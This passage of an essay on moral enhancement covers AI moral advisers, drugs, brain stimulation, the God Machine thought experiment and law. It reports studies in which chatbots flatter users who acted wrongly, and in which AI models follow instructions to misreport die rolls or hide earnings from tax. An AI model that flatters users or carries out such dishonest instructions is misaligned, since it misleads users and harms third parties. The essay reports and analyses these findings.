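Advice mainly improves judgement, but better judgement was not enough to make Ruth send an honest reading. Suppose the manager faces 100 moral decisions a year. She judges 70% of them correctly and acts on her judgement 60% of the time, so she does the right thing in 42 cases (100 × 0.7 × 0.6). An adviser could help her judge 90% correctly, or something else could get her to act on her judgement 90% of the time.

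| | Does right | Acts on a wrong judgement | Fails to act on her judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 42 | 18 | 40 |
| Judgement at 90% | 54 | 6 | 40 |
| Follow-through at 90% | 63 | 27 | 10 |
| Both at 90% | 81 | 9 | 10 |

These figures hold only if she is equally likely to act on right and wrong judgements, and they leave out cases in which she does right by luck. They also slightly favour follow-through, because it rises by 30 percentage points and judgement by only 20. If follow-through also rose by 20 points, she would do right in 56 cases, only two more than with better judgement. But even with perfect judgement she would do right in only 60, because she would still fail to act on two in five of her conclusions.

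Stronger follow-through would also lead her to act on more wrong judgements, 27 a year instead of 18. John's judgements about Chinese people are nearly always wrong, so more resolve would make him worse. This is a reason to be careful with drugs and brain stimulation meant to strengthen people's motives. It also means that advice has some value even when it changes little on its own.

A good argument may improve both moral judgement and behaviour in real life. Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues tested this in 2020 with human teachers. They assigned 1,332 students to a class discussion about the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity, then obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of them. Among students who had discussed meat, the share of purchases of about $5 or more that included meat fell from 52% to 45%, while it stayed at 52% in the other group. The difference in opinion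 was larger. After the classes, 43% of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. A trial of an AI moral adviser could usefully copy this method, because receipts record what people bought and not just what they said they would buy.

An adviser might also directly help people do what they judge to be right. Savulescu and Maslen's AI could prompt the manager at the moment of temptation, when she isn't thinking about last year's ethics course. It could also write the honest report for her, so that she only has to press "send". Both kinds of help would make honesty easier without making her care more about the town.

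### Flattery and willingness to apologise

Ordinary chatbots often take the user's side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In one case, someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether this was wrong. The top-voted human answer explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o, one of the 11 models, replied that it wasn't wrong, praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate (The Decoder, *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*).

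That question came from a set of 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. Reddit users are not moral experts, but they are unlikely to misjudge such ordinary behaviour half the time.

In the study's preprint, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe two experiments on how such answers affect people. In one, 804 participants imagined being someone whom most Reddit users had blamed for a conflict. They then read an AI response saying they were either in the right or in the wrong. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the AI to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. Afterwards, participants rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise,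 improve the situation and change their behaviour.

| Flattering AI compared with critical AI | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 28% lower | 10% lower |

The effect was much smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because a chatbot couldn't talk them out of what they knew about the conflict. But a 10% drop after one conversation could matter if people consult a chatbot about every quarrel.

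Both experiments compared flattery with criticism, and neither had a group that received no advice. The gap may therefore arise partly because flattery made people less willing to apologise and partly because criticism made them more willing. If criticism did make them more willing, that is encouraging for designers of AI moral advisers, but less so if the criticism was undeserved. The critical AI told participants they were in the wrong whatever they had done, and some may have had nothing to apologise for.

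Cheng and colleagues also noticed that the flattering AI mentioned the other person in the conflict, and that person's point of view, less often. An adviser could fairly easily do the opposite, for example by bringing up the families who drink from the river when the manager asks about her bonus. Changing the tone would probably achieve less. According to The Decoder, flattery had the same effect when the response was neutral in tone, and when participants knew that it came from an AI.

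Participants preferred the AI that flattered them. They rated its answers about 9% higher, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. They called it "objective" and "fair" about as often as other participants described the critical AI that way. A company that sold a Socratic assistant would therefore have to compete with products that leave customers feeling better about themselves. Companies have other motives too, and ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy. The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025, so current ones may flatter people less.

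### Cheating through a machine

People also use AI to act for them, which can make them more comfortable with dishonesty. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked 597 people to report ten die rolls. Participants earned 1 cent for reporting a 1, 2 cents for a 2, and so on, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the rest had to instruct a machine to do it.

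| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each number | About 75% |
| They chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| They set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who did were very similar. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how easily people can avoid admitting to themselves that they are cheating. Someone who writes a rule to report every 2 as a 6 knows she is ordering a lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the machine to work out how to misreport.

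The dial may exaggerate the difference, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest and even a slight turn towards profit counted as cheating. But the main results held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers, which a slight turn would barely change. So if the chemical plant's owners tell an AI to keep reported emissions low, they may get false readings that none of them would have explicitly asked for.

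When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating in the dice game. They didn't ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from human agents. When the instructions called for as much cheating as possible, human agents obeyed about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. AI models obeyed about 95% of the time in the dice game and about 60% of the time in a second task, which involved hiding earnings from a tax that went to the Red Cross. A technician may refuse to help a dishonest manager, and replacing the technician with an obedient AI removes that protection.

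Köbis and colleagues tried to make the models more honest by adding reminders. A general message about fairness and integrity had little effect on three of the four models in the dice game. The most effective message forbade misreporting the rolls and came at the end of the user's instructions. This is awkward in practice because someone would have to anticipate each kind of cheating. All four models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

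Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* studied a game in which players contribute to a shared fund and risk losing their remaining money if the fund falls short. Groups cooperated more when players handed their moves to artificial agents. One likely reason is that a player who commits in advance can't back out when she feels tempted or sees someone else being selfish. The plant manager could likewise authorise an AI in January, with no leak and no bonus at stake, to report any leak that year. This would make her more likely to follow through without making her any braver.

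The two findings are compatible. Köbis's dial let people profit from a lie without explicitly requesting it, whereas the manager's instruction would explicitly request the honest act before she had any reason to avoid it. An AI can help people act on their better intentions or their worse ones, depending partly on how its controls are designed.

None of these experiments shows whether AI permanently changes how people behave. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions right after a conversation, not whether anyone later apologised. Köbis and colleagues measured what people did for money, which is better evidence, but each person could earn at most 60 cents in the dice game. Neither study reports how participants behaved in the following weeks.

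### Loss of moral skill, dependence and blame

Even an AI adviser that is always right could leave people worse at moral thinking. Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, fears that people's "moral muscles" will waste away if computers spare them the effort of deciding, until they can no longer question the practices of their own society. *Rage against the authority machines* adds that other skills can't make up for this loss, because the ability to reason about right and wrong is part of being human.

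A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues may show such a decline in doctors. It followed Polish specialists who had begun using AI to spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share in which they found a growth fell from 28.4% before they started using it to 22.4% afterward. The study did not assign doctors at random, so something else that changed between the two periods may have caused part of the fall. Spotting a growth is also not much like deciding whether to tell the truth. Still, these were experienced doctors, and the decline appeared within months.

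Using a machine can also build skill. *Rage against the authority machines* cites research in which professional Go players improved after studying how AI programs played. The man who placed AlphaGo's stones could have won without learning anything, so the benefit depends on whether people study the machine's moves or just copy them. Berber argues that a user might learn something even from an adviser built on her own values. If she says that she cares about animals and then sees what this means for her shopping, she may understand the value better or begin to doubt it.

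Losing moral skill is more serious than becoming slow at long division, even if an AI adviser is always available, because people need moral judgement to recognise bad moral advice. A driver whose navigation system fails will notice when she arrives in the wrong place, but a manager who follows bad moral advice may notice nothing. Errors would also spread if everyone in the town consulted the same adviser, because nobody would be left to point out its mistakes. People who think for themselves at least make different mistakes from one another.

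Delacroix recommends building systems that regularly jolt users out of their moral habits. For instance, an adviser could withhold its recommendation until the manager had written down her own, or introduce her to someone who had fallen ill. Users may find this irritating, and it would take time they had hoped to save.

People can also come to depend on an AI adviser without losing any skill, because they prefer it to other people. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which 30% of teenagers said they talked to an AI instead of a person for serious conversations. Some of them may have nobody else to talk to, and for them a chatbot could be much better than nothing. But friends and relatives have their own views and may have heard the other side of a quarrel. A chatbot usually hears only one side, so it should be especially ready to suggest that people talk to the person they have fallen out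 with.

When something goes wrong, an AI also gives everyone involved something or someone else to blame. The manager can say that she followed the system's advice, and the supplier can say that the manager asked the wrong question. Köbis and colleagues suggest avoiding controls that make it easy to claim ignorance, and always letting people choose not to delegate. After trying the task both with and without delegating, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future. Delegating to a machine may also leave more evidence than a quiet word with a subordinate, since a manager will find it hard to deny turning a dial if the system records its position.

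### What closer merger would change

The manager would become more dependent on the adviser if it were implanted in her brain. She can close a chatbot or ask a friend for a second opinion. With an implant that advised her all day, she would hardly ever practise deciding alone, and losing it might feel like a brain injury. Miletić (2021), in *Human-Artificial Intelligence Symbiosis*, proposes pairing a child with an AI companion that adapts to the child's moral development. This might encourage good habits before bad ones form. But if the companion later went wrong, the child would have no earlier, independent judgement to fall back on. Miletić also warns that the distribution of such companions could increase existing inequalities of power and endanger democracy, and proposes regulation.

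It is less clear that merger would make the loss of skill worse. If an implant can be part of someone's mind, as Otto's notebook may be part of his, then the merged manager still has the skill, and some of it is stored in the implant. That is little reassurance if a company can alter the implant, because she might no longer have enough judgement outside it to notice the change.

As a person merges with an AI, her responsibility could become less clear and then clearer. While she approved only 1 decision in 100, she would have an excuse for almost everything. Once she and the AI acted as one system, she could no longer blame it as she might a colleague, though she might still have a case against its manufacturer.

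Flattery would be the most dangerous, because a person can question advice only if she recognises it as advice. The manager can reread a chatbot's praise on a screen and wonder whether it is true. If an implant could ever put the praise directly into her head, she might hear in her own inner voice that she had done nothing wrong, and could easily mistake that thought for her conscience.

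## Biomedical moral enhancement, and whether to compel it

Advice from an AI does little for someone who already knows what is right and doesn't want to do it. If the plant manager lies out of greed or fear, a drug or a weak electric current through her scalp might help more than an argument, because it could act on the greed or fear itself. Such methods have shifted people's choices in laboratory games, usually slightly and sometimes for the worse. A few philosophers nevertheless think human survival may depend on better methods, and some have argued that governments should make everyone use them.

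### Weakening the motives that get in the way

Critics of enhancement often say that it harms people who go without. A student who takes a memory drug, for example, may beat other applicants to a job. Douglas chose moral enhancement as a counter-example because other people usually gain when someone's motives improve.

Douglas also wanted an example that didn't depend on a disputed theory of morality. Some philosophers think the best motives come from correct reasoning, and others think they come from emotions such as sympathy. He therefore proposed weakening "counter-moral emotions", which obstruct good motives on either view. One is aversion to a racial group, which can bias a person's reasoning and limit her sympathy. Another is impulsive aggression, which makes it hard to reason or sympathize. He accepts that aggression is sometimes useful, as when a passer-by has to stop an attack in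 the street.

Douglas imagines a man called Smith, who will have some bad motives unless he takes a pill. The pill weakens the emotions responsible and has no side effects, and Smith takes it freely and for the best possible reasons. Douglas thinks taking it is permissible. The philosopher Michael Sandel criticises enhancement as a refusal to accept what life has given us, but Douglas replies that people should refuse to accept bad motives. Some people would call the pill unnatural, but so is most medicine. The pill also wouldn't make Smith less free, because it would weaken emotions that get in the way of his better motives.

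Douglas assumes that the pill would have no side effects and that no one would be forced to take it, so his argument shows at most that such a pill would be acceptable in principle. It gives no reason to expect such a pill soon.

He also considers whether selfish people would exploit someone with better motives. Two people fish in a depleted bay and agree on a quota. One of them is selfish and can tell whether the other will keep to it. Douglas gives two versions, in which the selfish partners, Jim and Sam, value future fish slightly differently:

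| Payoff to the selfish partner | If the other overfishes | If the other keeps to the quota |
|---|---|---|
| Jim keeps to the quota | 5 | 10 |
| Jim overfishes | 1 | 11 |
| Sam keeps to the quota | 1 | 10 |
| Sam overfishes | 5 | 9 |

If Jim's partner takes the pill and starts keeping to the quota, Jim starts overfishing, because 11 is more than 10. If Sam's partner does the same, Sam stops overfishing. Douglas concludes that moral enhancement probably wouldn't increase free-riding overall. That seems right for ordinary life, but a country that enhanced its leaders would want to know whether its rivals would respond like Jim or like Sam.

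Harris doubts that a drug could target the right emotions. He thinks racial aversion, unlike a fear of spiders, rests largely on false beliefs, which education can correct. He also fears that a drug that dulled a person's aversion to other races might dull her aversion to torturers. Douglas answered him in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, defending the idea that a treatment could weaken racial aversion directly. They may both be right about different people. Someone who believes a slander about her neighbours needs the facts, but someone else may already know it is false and still flinch when they sit next to her.

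### Small-group morals and world-destroying technology

Persson and Savulescu went much further than Douglas. In 2008 they argued that moral enhancement was urgent, in five steps that Harris quotes in full:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress allows ever smaller groups, and even individuals, to harm millions of people.
3. In a population as large as humanity, some people will want to do this unless moral enhancement is very widespread.
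4. Moral enhancement on that scale is not yet possible.
5. Until it is, scientific progress is in one respect for the worse.

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) trace the danger to human evolution. For most of human history, people lived in groups small enough for everyone to know each other, and their tools affected only their immediate surroundings. Human morals evolved to suit those conditions, so people care most about those near them. Now people have nuclear weapons and can change the climate. Dietrich also blames evolution, but Persson and Savulescu want to repair humans rather than replace them.

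Persson and Savulescu defend the first step with the example of a driver, who could kill several people on any day by driving into a crowd but may never have a chance to save as many. Harris replies with the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who helped stop a man from blowing up an airliner over Detroit in 2009 and probably saved about 290 people within minutes. Persson and Savulescu answer that chances to save so many people are rare because somebody must first put those lives in danger. They also compare a life to a house of cards, which needs nearly all its cards in place to stand and falls if one is removed.

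Their best example is Ultimate Harm, their term for making worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. One person with the right weapon might cause it. Killing that person in time would prevent it that day, but nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue forever.

This makes the danger serious, but it doesn't show that moral enhancement is the best response. Harris points out that a careless or stupid person could cause a catastrophe as easily as a wicked one, and that better science might protect people from asteroids and epidemics as well as from one another. He accuses Persson and Savulescu of wanting to pause scientific progress. They deny this and say they want researchers to look for moral enhancements as part of that progress.

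Persson and Savulescu also argue that traditional moral education is too slow, because morals have improved far less than technology since the time of Confucius, Buddha and Socrates. Yet they quote an estimate by the psychologist Steven Pinker that twentieth-century wars would have killed two billion people, not 100 million, if they had been as deadly as the wars of a typical tribal society. If that is roughly right, people became about 20 times less likely to die in war without any biomedical enhancement. Persson and Savulescu reply that a single outbreak of violence could now kill everyone, so a lower average death rate is not enough.

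That reply creates a problem for their remedy, because the few people who want to kill everyone are the least likely to volunteer for moral enhancement. Suppose at any time 100 people would destroy the world if they could, and each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding in a given year. Suppose also that enhancement works on 95% of those who receive it, but only 10 of the 100 would volunteer.

| | Dangerous people who remain | Chance of destruction within 50 years |
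|---|---|---|
| No enhancement | 100 | 99% |
| Voluntary enhancement | About 90 | 99% |
| Compulsory enhancement | 5 | 22% |

The figures are invented, but they show why Persson and Savulescu were drawn to compulsion. They also support Harris's complaint that even compulsory enhancement would reduce the danger without removing it. If tighter control of weapons cut each person's annual chance to a twentieth of its original level, the risk would also fall to 22%, even if no one were enhanced.

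Voluntary enhancement would do more about climate change, since many of the millions of people who contribute to it might welcome a drug that made them care a little more about future generations.

### What drugs and brain stimulation do in the laboratory

Persson and Savulescu think altruism and a sense of justice have a biological basis, partly because identical twins resemble each other in these traits. They also cite evidence that women are on average more empathetic than men, and suggest making men more like women in this respect. But scientists may not know how to change a trait even if it is partly inherited, and upbringing may explain some of the difference between the sexes.

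Serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between neurons, is one candidate for moral enhancement. In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues gave about two dozen healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that increases serotonin's effects. The volunteers became less willing to approve of killing one person to save several in emotionally vivid cases, such as pushing someone in front of a train. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in a game where rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing. It is hard to say whether this made them more moral. A utilitarian would want the larger number saved, and someone who accepts an unfair offer may be forgiving or just letting a greedy person win.

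A larger experiment in 2015 suggests that the drug doesn't specifically increase concern for others. Crockett and colleagues asked 175 volunteers how much money they would give up to spare themselves or a stranger a painful electric shock.

| Average payment to prevent one shock | To themselves | To a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 35p | 44p |
| Citalopram | 60p | 73p |

Citalopram increased both payments by about 70%, so it seems to have made people more averse to both their own pain and other people's, though the strangers still benefited. People who took levodopa, a drug for Parkinson's disease, no longer paid more to protect a stranger than to protect themselves. Neither of Crockett's citalopram results seems to have had a large independent replication.

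Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, once looked more promising. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues found that 29 men who had sniffed it entrusted about 17% more money to a stranger than 29 who had sniffed a placebo. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues, including Ernst Fehr from the original study, repeated the experiment with 677 people and reported in 2020 that oxytocin had no overall effect on trust. In 2016 Anthony Lane and colleagues had reported that most of their laboratory's oxytocin experiments found no effect, and that journals had been reluctant to publish those results.

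Oxytocin may also encourage people to favour their own group. In 2011 Carsten De Dreu and colleagues asked Dutch men whether they would sacrifice one person to save five. Men who had sniffed oxytocin were less willing to sacrifice someone with a Dutch name than someone with an Arab or German one, while the names made little difference to men given a placebo. This experiment was also small, so it deserves the same caution as the early work on trust. If the effect is real, oxytocin would strengthen the small-group morality that Persson and Savulescu blame for the world's danger.

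Brain stimulation has also produced a mixed result. Christian Ruff and colleagues (2013) had 63 women play a game in which one player decided how much money to share with another. In some rounds, the other player could punish her for sharing too little. The researchers passed a weak current through the scalp to change activity in the right lateral prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain. When the current increased activity there, players shared more under threat of punishment but less when nobody could punish them. Reducing activity had the opposite effect. Players' views about what was fair stayed the same in both cases.

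So the current that improved compliance made people less generous of their own accord. It would have made them more like Pavel, who reports leaks because a meter monitors him. Sabrina Strang and colleagues partly confirmed this in 2015. They disrupted a nearby brain region with magnetic pulses, and people shared less under threat of punishment.

Other experiments have had better results. In 2017 Ruff's group reported that stimulating a nearby region made people lie less about die rolls for money, though not when the lie would benefit someone else. In a 2026 study of 44 volunteers, the group synchronised activity between the front of the brain and an area further back, and the volunteers gave slightly more money to others. Both studies measured choices made during a laboratory session, and nobody knows whether the volunteers were more honest or generous the following week.

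*Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, a 2017 review, concludes from such studies that stimulation affects particular capacities rather than morality as a whole, so it is likely to improve some behaviour and leave the rest unchanged or make it worse. More empathy, for instance, might make a person kinder to her own group and harsher towards its enemies. This counts against any plan that relies on one treatment to make everyone morally better in every way.

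In 2012 Sylvia Terbeck, Savulescu and colleagues directly tested Douglas's example of racial aversion by giving 36 white volunteers either a placebo or propranolol, a drug that slows the heart and dampens some emotional reactions. Propranolol removed the average bias on a test that measures how quickly people link black and white faces with good and bad words. But the volunteers' stated attitudes didn't change, and scores on this test predict discrimination poorly, so the drug may have weakened an automatic reaction without making anyone fairer.

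### What treatment does to behaviour outside the laboratory

The evidence from patients, some of whom take drugs for years, is better. Paul Lichtenstein and colleagues followed more than 25,000 Swedes with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and reported in 2012 that the crime rate was 32% lower for men and 41% lower for women while they were taking medication for it. The researchers compared each person's time on medication with the same person's time off it, so a difference in character between people who do and don't take medication can't explain the result. But people may be more likely to keep taking their tablets when their lives are going well, which could explain part of it.

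Randomized trials avoid this problem. In 2009 Emil Coccaro and colleagues reported a trial of fluoxetine, another antidepressant that acts on serotonin, in 100 people with a disorder that causes explosive anger. The drug reduced their aggression over 12 weeks, although fewer than half of those who took it largely or fully stopped having outbursts. A much larger Australian trial, ReINVEST, offered a similar drug or a placebo to more than 600 men with records of impulsive violence. Its results, published in 2025, showed no clear fall in violent offending overall, but the men who received the drug committed fewer acts of domestic violence.

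Persson and Savulescu give the example of drugs that lower testosterone in men who are sexually attracted to children. They say that no improvement in a man's reasoning would reduce his risk of offending as effectively. A Swedish trial of 52 such men, published in 2020, found that one injection reduced their risk factors within two weeks, but the trial was too short to show whether they committed fewer crimes. The drugs also take away most of a man's sexual enjoyment, so Persson and Savulescu would prefer a treatment that redirected his desire towards adults.

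All these treatments reduce an impulse, and none seems to make people care more about others or judge better. They might help a man who hits his partner in a rage and regrets it an hour later. But the manager of the chemical plant is calm when she works out which false number the regulator will believe, so reducing an impulse is unlikely to stop her. A terrorist who spends five years making a virus needs unusually good impulse control, so these drugs would not stop him and might help him concentrate.

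In 2017 Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine reviewed seven of the interventions that advocates had cited and judged none of them practical as a moral enhancement. Studies since then haven't changed that conclusion much. Persson and Savulescu themselves say that effective techniques are not imminent and may come too late.

### Compulsory, covert or voluntary

Their early support for compulsion depended on such techniques becoming available. In 2008 they wrote that there were "strong reasons" to make safe moral enhancements obligatory, as education is, since the people who most needed them would be least inclined to take them. They also compared moral enhancement to the fluoride that some countries add to drinking water. The comparison with education is helpful because states already shape children's characters without their consent, and few people object to compulsory lessons about honesty. But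 a pupil can argue with her teacher and, as an adult, reject what she learned, while she may find it harder to reject a change in the part of her brain she would use to reconsider it.

Parker Crutchfield argued in 2019 that if moral enhancement should be compulsory, it should also be covert. He treats a compulsory programme as a matter of public health, like vaccination, and claims that a secret one would promote public health values, including liberty, equality and autonomy, better than an open one. This sounds perverse, but some of it makes sense. An open programme would need police to find people who refused and force them to take the drug. A secret programme, perhaps using the water supply, would reach everybody equally, and nobody would feel that the state was interfering with them.

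Secrecy has serious drawbacks, though. If the drug made some people ill, their doctors wouldn't know the cause. Voters couldn't stop a programme they had never heard of, and once it leaked they would have good reason to distrust their tap water and vaccines. The programme would also require thousands of officials to lie for years to the people it was meant to make more moral. Crutchfield argues only that moral enhancement should be secret if it is compulsory, so a reader who finds secret drugging unacceptable can conclude instead that enhancement should not be compulsory.

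In *Voluntary moral enhancement and the survival-at-any-cost bias*, Rakić (2014) agrees with Persson and Savulescu that moral enhancement could help with the gap between what people believe is right and what they do, which he thinks Harris takes too lightly. But he wants enhancement to be voluntary. In a passage quoted in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, he says that people must choose between freedom, which he considers essential to being human, and extra assurance that humanity will survive. On this view, compulsory enhancement would itself be a kind of Ultimate Harm, because it would take away humanity's collective capacity for morality.

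Rakić's point is too strong if applied to any treatment that now exists. People who took a compulsory drug for bad temper would still fall in love, argue about politics and decide whether to keep their promises. His point is much more convincing against a treatment powerful enough to stop anyone from ever wanting to do serious wrong, and only such a treatment would address Persson and Savulescu's worry about terrorists.

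Rakić still has to explain what voluntary enhancement could do about people who refuse it. He has suggested combining it with changes made before birth, before the child has a will to override. But the child might later object that her parents did to her what Rakić would forbid the state to do to an adult. For people already alive, he could say that voluntary enhancement would improve most of the population and that the police could deal with the dangerous few.

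Consent may not remove every objection. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* argues that biomedical techniques bypass a person's reasoning even when she has agreed to them, and so make her a passive recipient of her own improvement. Cognitive therapy, however, requires her to take part. Savulescu, Douglas and Persson answer a similar worry in *Reply to Commentaries*. They argue that enhancement would most plausibly preserve autonomy when the person chooses it autonomously and it weakens a desire that was restricting her autonomy. A father who hates his temper and takes fluoxetine to stop shouting at his children fits this description. He has thought about what kind of parent he wants to be, and the drug helps him become that parent. Someone who takes a drug because her employer insists on it doesn't fit, even if she formally consents.

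### The freedom to fall

Harris's best-known objection comes from *Paradise Lost*, in which Milton's God says he made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris takes this to mean that people have what they need to do right, and that their goodness is worth something only because they could do wrong. If a treatment makes wrongdoing impossible, he says, virtue disappears along with freedom, because "there is no virtue in doing what you must". He adds that freedom may be more precious than life and that he would not want to give it up to survive, though he admits he might lack the courage to choose freedom.

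Persson and Savulescu reply that moral enhancement does not take away freedom on either of two views of what freedom requires. If people can be free even though earlier causes determine everything they do, then enhancement changes some of those causes and leaves people as free as before. If freedom instead requires choices that nothing fully determines, then no drug can fully determine them either.

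The first half of this reply proves less than Persson and Savulescu need. Even if causes determine everything, some causes make people less free than others. A hypnotist who plants a decision in someone's mind restricts her freedom in a way that a friend who persuades her does not. So it matters how the enhancement works. Persson and Savulescu say that enhanced people would act for the same reasons as the most moral people do now. A kind woman who couldn't bring herself to torture a child isn't less free than a cruel man who could.

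Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, also deny that a drug would make people feel intense sympathy regardless of the facts. Sympathy is always for something, such as another person's pain, so a drug that stopped people from noticing the pain couldn't increase their sympathy for it. Persson and Savulescu want people to feel more sympathy when there is reason to.

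Harris's objection therefore has little force against drugs like citalopram, which leave people able to lie, steal and kill. It applies much better to a device that removes the ability to do wrong, such as the God Machine.

### The God Machine and the man it stopped

In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, Savulescu and Persson (2012) imagine a machine that stops people from deciding to murder, torture or rape. It changes their minds within nanoseconds, without their noticing. It does not prevent petty theft or tax evasion, because its creators think interfering with freedom is bad and justified only to prevent a much greater evil.

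Two imaginary neighbours illustrate how the machine affects freedom. Nadia has never considered killing anyone, so the machine has never altered her thinking. Victor wants his brother's share of an inheritance, and one evening he is about to decide to drown his brother. The machine changes his mind, but he thinks he has had second thoughts and never learns that it intervened.

Persson and Savulescu have a good argument about Nadia, adapted from a thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In it, a mechanism in someone's brain would force her to decide rightly if she were about to decide wrongly. If she decides rightly for her own reasons, the mechanism stays idle, and it is hard to see why she should get less credit than anyone else. Similarly, a woman who stays in a room because she enjoys the company, not knowing that the door is locked, stays freely even though she couldn't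 leave.

This argument doesn't help Victor, because in his case the mechanism did act. He didn't spare his brother for reasons of his own, so he deserves no praise for it, although he may think he does. *Objections to the God Machine thought experiment* raises the related objection that people seem unable to earn praise for abstaining from very serious wrongs once the machine exists. Victor's friends can't tell whether he is decent or the machine stops him every week, and they can't be sure about Nadia either, even though she deserves their trust.

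Victor has lost freedom even though he doesn't know it. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) gives the example of someone whose government has secretly cancelled her passport. She has lost something even if she never tries to travel. He also imagines seriously ill people who keep a lethal dose of painkillers in case life becomes unbearable, and a God Machine that secretly swaps the drugs for sugar pills. These people would be worse off even if they died naturally without ever trying to take the pills.

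Harris is right that a person can lose a freedom without knowing it, but his examples involve freedoms that people have good reason to want. Travellers and dying patients are making decisions about their own lives, whereas Victor lost the ability to end his brother's life by drowning him. Specker, Focquaert, Raus and colleagues (2014), in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, quote Savulescu and Persson's argument that the law already denies people the freedom to commit serious crimes, and that any further loss of freedom would matter less than the absence of victims. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, thinks it is hard to explain, even with a more careful version of Harris's objection, why the freedom to fall should outweigh the value of people behaving morally. In Victor's case, that freedom clearly does not outweigh the value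 of his behaving morally.

The secrecy is harder to defend. Suppose that someone or something else had stopped Victor:

| What stops Victor | Does his brother live? | Does Victor know? | Are his motives better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | – | No |
| A police officer at the door | Yes | Yes | Perhaps later |
| The God Machine, secretly | Yes | No | No |
| The God Machine, which then tells him | Yes | Yes | Perhaps later |
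| An effective drug he chose to take last year | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The secret machine saves Victor's brother but leaves Victor as greedy as before, and because he doesn't know what he nearly did, he has no reason to change. He can't apologise, ask for help or move away, and his brother will go on having dinner with him. Persson and Savulescu rightly say that people could still learn from smaller wrongs such as tax evasion, and that nobody should have to die so that Victor can learn from murder. But Victor could also learn from an attempted murder if the machine told him about it. He might then choose a moral enhancement so that the machine would never need to stop him again. This would be better for both brothers and would save just as many lives.

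Telling Victor would not settle whether the machine makes Nadia less free. In *Better living through chemistry*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that such a machine could make people unfree even if it never intervened. He relies on Philip Pettit's idea that freedom means not being under someone else's power. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could become cruel. Nadia is likewise under the power of whoever controls the machine, even though it has never changed her thoughts. Sparrow also thinks that people are far more likely to misuse technology for shaping behaviour than to use it well.

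Persson and Savulescu reply that the machine would restrict freedom far less than slavery does, and that an elected assembly could review the list of forbidden acts. Some entries, such as killing innocent people, would be permanent, and the machine would change the minds of any members who were about to remove them. There would also be acts that the assembly could never add to the list. But somebody would have to write the first version of the list, and if Persson and Savulescu are right about human morals, that person would have the same limited sympathies as everyone else. If it forbade any plan to switch the machine off, people who began to wonder whether they should do so would lose interest in the idea.

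## Norms, regulation and law enforcement

The God Machine would stop a murderer by changing his mind. Police, inspectors and disapproving neighbours already stop some murderers without altering anyone's brain. They change people's situations by making wrongdoers more likely to be caught, increasing the penalties or giving people a reputation to lose. Under enough of this pressure, the manager of the chemical plant might send an honest reading without caring any more about the town.

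### Good conduct without good motives

Immanuel Kant described such a person in 1785, a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can safely buy from him, but only because cheating would be bad for business. Kant says that the shopkeeper acts in accordance with duty but not from duty, and that his honesty has no moral worth. The same is true of Pavel, who reports leaks because a meter would show if he had hidden them.

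But Kant's standard also denies moral worth to helping others purely out of natural sympathy. A drug that made people more sympathetic would therefore not give their actions moral worth, and neither would the sympathy that Dietrich wants in his machines. Anyone who rejects law on Kantian grounds has to reject several of the alternatives too.

Kant himself thought that good conduct could come before good motives. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he wrote that even a nation of devils could run a state if they were intelligent, because selfish people can agree on laws that restrain them all. He expected the moral education of a people to follow from a good constitution. Aristotle likewise thought that lawmakers make citizens good by training them in good habits. A driver may first wear a seat belt to avoid a fine, later put it on without thinking, and eventually scold passengers who don't. Similarly,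 after ten years of reporting leaks, Pavel might feel that hiding one would be dishonest.

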